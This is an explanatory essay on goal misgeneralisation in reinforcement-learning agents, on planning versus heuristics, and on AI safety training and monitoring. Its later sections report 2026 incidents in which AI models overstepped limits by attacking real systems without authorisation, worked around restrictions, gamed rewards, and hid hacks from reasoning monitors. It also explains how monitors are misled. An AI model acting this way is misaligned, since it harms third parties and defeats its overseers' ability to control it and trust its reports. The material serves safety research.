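Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in practice by comparing training on fixed mixtures of levels with training on levels chosen by two kinds of adversary. One kind stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. The other also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones, such as moving a wall. In mazes where the cheese was usually in a corner, training on a fixed mixture failed until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Training with any of the adversaries succeeded with 1 per cent, and with some of them it succeeded with less.

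The best results came from the adversary that changed levels, when it was also given the highest possible score on each one. It largely prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three test games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But the researchers had to calculate the highest scores with a separate algorithm for each game, which is rarely possible for more realistic tasks.

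A more practical way to estimate regret treats the agent's best score so far on a level as the best possible score. This failed in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely got high scores by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates of the best possible score were too low and the regret on those levels looked small. As a result, training with the adversary that changed levels did worse than training on a fixed mixture.

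Adversaries also failed when separating levels were extremely rare or absent, unless they could create such levels by changing existing ones. Some otherwise successful agents did not reach the cheese when it was in particular positions. Training for longer on a fixed mixture of levels only partly substituted for using an adversary. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, longer training gradually corrected the agent's goal when 0.1 per cent of levels separated the cheese from the dish. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the adversaries achieved in 200 million.

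In the same game, the input format strongly affected which goal the agent learned. The agent's input normally marked the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one. When both had one layer, every training method was fairly resistant to the wrong goal, even with few levels that separated the two goals. The extra layers had made the dish, the proxy goal, more prominent and therefore easier to learn, although the levels and rewards were the same.

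### Predicting a goal from the training history

In a much larger experiment, an object's features also affected which goals agents learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in small mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, making 12 possible objects. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, giving 108 agents with different histories in total. They trained another 190 agents with an irrelevant object present.

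The 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects. Brown and Young tested them on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. They used 100 mazes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used three-quarters of an agent's results to fit a score for each object. These scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

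The shape of the training object usually affected an agent's preferences more than its colour did. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses mainly looked for crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly looked for red objects. Agents also kept old goals after training on new ones, so an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new feature.

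Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model of training. It gives each feature a value, adds up the values of an object's features, and assumes that training raises the total for the current goal to a fixed level. Suppose the level is 2, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
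| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. The second stage therefore adds only 1 more, divided equally between "red" and "cross". The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 numbers fitted to all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent when the researchers counted only the attempts in which the agent reached an object. A version based only on the latest training goal did much worse. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices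 of agents with two stages far better than chance.

The model left much of the agents' behaviour unexplained. Its error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices reduced the error to 0.092, so the model missed some stable preferences, and some behaviour did not fit any fixed set of scores. The order of training clearly mattered for goals with a shared feature, but a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. The model may not yet represent the effects of order correctly.

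Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they could not measure how much chance affected an individual result. They also used a single network design, of a type that earlier research had found to favour shape over colour. The model needs results from many trained agents before it can make predictions, so a developer could not use it to find out in advance which features will matter in an unfamiliar environment.

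Agents whose training objects had more distinct features tended to pursue more kinds of object, so greater variety did not make the agents' goals more specific either.

### Several goals in one network

An agent may also pursue different goals in different situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner. In tests on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some square, the network usually reached the cheese but sometimes went to the corner.

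The agent's choice depended partly on the maze. A formula using three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would go for the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This resembles the context-dependent influences that shard theory describes.

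Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decisive square in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 values in the layer containing these channels often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways.

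A later analysis of an agent with several targets found a different pattern. In Heist, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The researchers trained a small network on an unlimited supply of levels, then tested it in a maze with no locks, where it could go to any of the four objects first. It still went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

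This network used the same channels for all the targets, and the overall level of activity indicated which one came next. Adding a constant to all the activity in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in up to 94 per cent of tests. Subtracting a constant sent it to the red key in up to 52 per cent. These changes altered the agent's target, but it could still find its way around the maze. However, such changes can push a network outside its normal range of activity, and most of the results came from a single saved copy of one network.

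### Whether an agent with a proxy goal is planning

An agent can pursue a proxy goal without planning, because a heuristic such as "run right" can produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a learned optimiser and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. Shah and colleagues also note that goal misgeneralisation can occur without explicit search.

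The formal test that Langosco and colleagues use for goal-directed behaviour does not settle whether an agent plans or follows heuristics. The test compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that responds only to the type of square in front of it. Each probability is an average over all possible goals or all possible rules of this kind. In a 20-by-20 grid, the test correctly classified paths to a goal's old position as goal-directed, and paths that imitated a lost agent as not goal-directed. But in an open grid, the heuristic "step towards the top right corner" also produces a direct path to the corner, so the test would classify that path as goal-directed too.

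The maze agents are better candidates for planning, because reaching a corner through unfamiliar walls takes more than running in one direction. But Mini and colleagues examined how the network represents its target, and did not establish how it finds a route. The effect of straight-line distance suggests that a heuristic at least influences the agent's choice of goal, because a planner comparing routes to the cheese and the corner would count steps, and straight-line distance would make no difference. A planner with an adjustable destination would explain the separate control of the target in the Heist agent, but so could a rule that moves the agent towards whichever region is marked.

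These experiments therefore show that agents can competently pursue the wrong goal, but they do not show that planning agents do so. There is little reason to think planning would prevent this, since training would reward a planner equally for pursuing either goal.

Researchers could test this by taking the kind of recurrent network that learned to plan in Sokoban and training it on mazes where the exit is always in the same corner. They would then move the exit and build pairs of mazes that differ only in a distant wall on the way to the now empty corner. If the agent's first move were right for reaching the corner in both mazes, and if editing the network's internal representation of the route changed the agent's path, this would be good evidence that the agent plans towards a proxy goal.

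## What a shift to planning means for keeping systems within intended behaviour

A wrong goal does little harm if an agent cannot pursue it. In situations unlike its training, an agent that relies on heuristics tends to become ineffective or to repeat habits that no longer fit. A planner can work out a new way to reach its goal, so it stays effective wherever its world model is accurate. It therefore matters more that developers give a planner the right goal and rule out unacceptable ways of reaching it.

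The difference is one of degree. Habits can also be harmful, as when Shah and colleagues' agent followed a misleading guide from one penalty to the next. Planners can also become ineffective, as the Sokoban network did when its routes faded before they reached distant targets. In a system with both, heuristics can override a correct plan, as they did in the chess network Leela.

Planners are also harder to test. With ten possible actions, there are a million sequences of six, and testers cannot check them all. If only a few are harmful, an agent that follows habits will probably never produce one. But if a harmful sequence is effective, a planner is likely to find it, because it searches for effective sequences.

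### A delivery agent at a locked door

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to flats. In training, either the building's front door was open or a resident opened it. One evening the door is locked and nobody answers. The company would want the robot to contact the recipient and wait, or take the parcel back.

A delivery robot that relies on heuristics might follow the rule "go to the address and push any door in the way". If a door is locked, the robot keeps pushing until its battery runs low. The parcel is late and the door may be damaged, but the fault is easy to see and an engineer can add a rule about locked doors. The next unfamiliar obstacle, such as a turnstile, will need another rule.

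A planning robot compares the ways of getting the parcel to the flat. Suppose it earns 10 points for delivering an ordinary parcel or 100 for urgent medicine, and loses 0.1 points for every minute it takes.

| Plan | Chance of delivery (%) | Minutes | Expected score, ordinary parcel | Expected score, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the parcel back | 0 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Contact the recipient and wait | 50 | 30 | 2 | 47 |
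| Go in through an unlocked fire exit | 90 | 5 | 8.5 | 89.5 |

The robot uses the fire exit because nothing in its reward discourages entering without permission. This omission made no difference in training because the robot never encountered a locked door there.

The company could subtract points for entering without permission. With an ordinary parcel, any penalty above 6.5 points makes waiting the better plan, but with the medicine the penalty has to exceed 42.5. A penalty that works for ordinary deliveries can therefore fail when the goal is worth more. A constraint that rules out every plan involving unauthorised entry would work in both cases.

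### Applying a constraint to new situations

The ability that leads the planning robot to the fire exit can also make the robot easier to restrict. If the company tells it never to enter a building without permission, it can check each plan against that instruction and reject the fire exit, an open window or slipping in behind a resident, even though nobody listed them. A heuristic robot would need to have learned a response to each one.

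This works only if the instruction affects the choice between plans and the robot recognises what the instruction covers. A robot that earns points for deliveries may benefit from interpreting the instruction loosely, such as by treating an unlocked fire exit as permission to enter.

A language model made a similar assumption in one of four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during a test of its hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. But it assumed, and almost never questioned, that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system from the exercise network and the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When researchers re-ran parts of the test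 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that evidence about permission could restrain the model, although it did not look for such evidence itself.

All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error, and none stated which systems it was allowed to attack. For a planner, the statement about the internet is part of the world model, so once it turned out to be false, no constraint remained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. The robot, for example, would be told "do not use the fire exits" instead of "the fire exits are locked".

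### Keeping the training tasks narrow

If diverse training favours search, developers could try to avoid search by restricting the tasks they train each system on. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many separate AI services that together offer all the abilities of a general system. One service might translate documents, another write programs and another schedule deliveries. Eric Drexler had developed this idea in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

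Hubinger and colleagues' toy model also gives an estimate of how much extra training this would require. In the earlier made-up example, a single system with 1,000 bits of training and a search procedure gets 48 bits for each of 100 instances. Suppose instead that 25 services share the same 1,000 bits and cover four instances each. Search has no advantage for any of them, as intended, but each instance gets only 10 bits. To reach 48 bits per instance, the services would need 4,800 bits in total, nearly five times as much training. The general system needs less because it builds one search procedure and uses it for all 100 instances.

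Developers have mostly chosen broad training, and a likely reason is that it improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, as in the *RLVE* experiments. Developers also cannot predict everything users will ask for, and a set of narrow services can fail on a request that none of them covers. Narrow systems are more competitive where the tasks are few and well defined, such as reading one type of medical scan.

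Even a narrow subject can contain many different problems. The Sokoban networks were trained on a single game and still learned to plan, and a service that schedules deliveries might learn to plan as well.

A set of services also needs something to decide which of them to use and to combine their results. If developers train a model to do this, it has to handle the full range of tasks, so training again pushes it towards planning. If programmers write the coordinating procedure by hand, it may still plan, but they can at least inspect how it does so.

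Narrow training at the end of development also does not make a broad model narrow. A model that has already learned about many subjects can apply what it learns from a few tasks to very different ones, as happened in experiments on cheating.

### Variety in safety training

Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the intended task, for example by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave an experimental model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments used in the development of Claude. The model learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained to do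 so.

The researchers then gave the model safety training using ordinary chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. More diverse safety training reduced this misbehaviour.

The result resembles that of the CoinRun agents, which did not learn to seek the coin. If all the safety training consists of conversations, "behave well" and "behave well in conversations" earn the same reward. Adding agentic tasks makes their rewards differ, which adding more conversations would not do.

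In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger test of how cheating spreads. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then put it in simulated computer systems, where another language model supplied the result of every action. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less.

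The 80 training environments were fairly varied, but cheating was possible in all of them. The variety may have helped the model learn a general tendency to seek high scores by any available means, rather than a few tricks for particular tasks. The experiment did not test this because it did not compare 80 environments with a smaller number.

Training environments designed to teach good behaviour can counter this tendency. Anthropic found that they substantially reduced reward hacking. In its later study of the four incidents, it found that adding more of these environments also reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. Anthropic measured this with a test it had kept out of training, so the improvement carried over to new cases. However, adding environments can increase both the amount and the variety of safety training, and the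 result does not separate their effects.

The content of safety training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic first taught models a document describing how they should behave, which improved how they generalised from later safety training. *Teaching Claude Why*, from the same month, found that safety training generalised better when it explained the reasons for good behaviour in diverse contexts. Explanations may particularly help a model that plans, because it can apply the reasons to actions that no example covered, but the same training could also teach a wider set of habits.

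None of this training has removed the problem. In a simulated version of one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so they might behave differently in a real system.

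Models may also do well on a known test and still fail in related ways. Anthropic reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail. In later case studies in agentic settings, models still altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting for them.

### Incidents in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases on real websites. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, or accessed data that was meant to require a token or a fee. In most, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

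A planner without the right constraint would behave this way, but training could produce the same behaviour without planning. If many training tasks require a second or third method after the first one fails, the model can learn to try something else whenever it is blocked, without needing to predict where the new attempt will lead. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests in particular select for persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

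Longer sequences are more suggestive of planning, but they can also come from a habit. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 completed several intermediate tasks because each removed an obstacle to the next. A planner could have foreseen the whole sequence, but an agent with the rule "if something is missing, get it" could also have produced it by dealing with one obstacle at a time.

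Researchers could distinguish planning from persistence with pairs of simulated tasks in which the same restriction blocks the model and the same workaround is available. The workaround would lead to the goal in one task but fail three steps later in the other, and the model would already have the information needed to predict that failure. A planner should attempt the workaround only in the first task, while a persistent agent without look-ahead should attempt it in both. Neither task should give the model a safety reason to avoid the workaround, because a refusal could then reflect a constraint rather than a prediction of failure.

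Anthropic's researchers ran a related test when they re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence about whether the systems were real or the attack was authorised. They kept the usefulness of the next step much the same, so their results are evidence of which constraints the models respected, not of how far ahead they looked. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued when the evidence that it was acting in the real world became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most of the re-runs.

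The incidents are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs, because researchers selected these transcripts for having gone wrong. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provide a more useful rate. Claude Mythos 5 had internet access in these tests and took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate is for one model in one kind of test, without the safeguards that restrict cyber activity in released models.

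Some precautions work whether a model plans or just keeps trying familiar alternatives. Isolating the test system blocks both kinds of agent if the isolation holds. Checking beforehand that a task has a permitted solution also helps, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one does not exist. The distinction matters more for security measures that block only known workarounds. Although an agent that tries familiar alternatives will eventually run out of them, a planner may find a workaround that the designers missed.

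### Reading plans as a safeguard

One possible safety advantage of a planner over a collection of heuristics is that people may be able to read its plan before it acts, as researchers did with the Sokoban networks. Nobody can yet do this reliably for everything a large language model plans, but these models often write out their reasoning, and another model can check that text for signs of trouble.

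What a model writes may give a false account of what led to its action. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When separate copies of the model saw individual pieces of that evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

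This reasoning also misled automated monitors. Researchers tested new monitors, which read the models' reasoning, on records of the three main incidents. The monitors caught two but missed the most serious one because they accepted Claude Mythos 5's explanation that no real system was at risk. Monitors built to block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) similarly reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

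Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. During a small training run at Google, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

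If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor that only looked for admissions of hacking would then have detected fewer hacks, even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change, although both runs were small and neither produced a released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The mistake is easy to make, and Anthropic also found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning. It changed its systems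 to reduce the risk.

Even without such mistakes, a more capable model may need to write out less of its reasoning because it can work through more steps in a single pass. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

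Researchers are therefore trying to read internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One turns a list of numbers from the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate recovery, so the description must contain information about the activity. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output did not mention this.

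A description that helps recover the numbers can still contain false statements, because training does not reward it for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

A simpler approach is to train probes to detect specific behaviours. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it fast enough to use while a model is working. Such a probe can give a warning without anyone having to read the model's plan. It might miss a new kind of cheating that lacks the same signal. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off the probe, the model might also learn to cheat without producing the signal, much as the model at Google learned to hack without mentioning it.

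Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain everything inside a network to working on methods that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

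A monitor could read the delivery robot's plan to "go in through the fire exit" and stop the robot before it moved. But if the robot's reasoning added that an unlocked exit means visitors are welcome, a monitor that relied on this claim would let it continue. The monitor therefore needs its own information about which doors the robot may use, and should check the route against that information regardless of the robot's reasoning. A separate lock on the fire exit would still keep the robot out if the monitor misread the plan.
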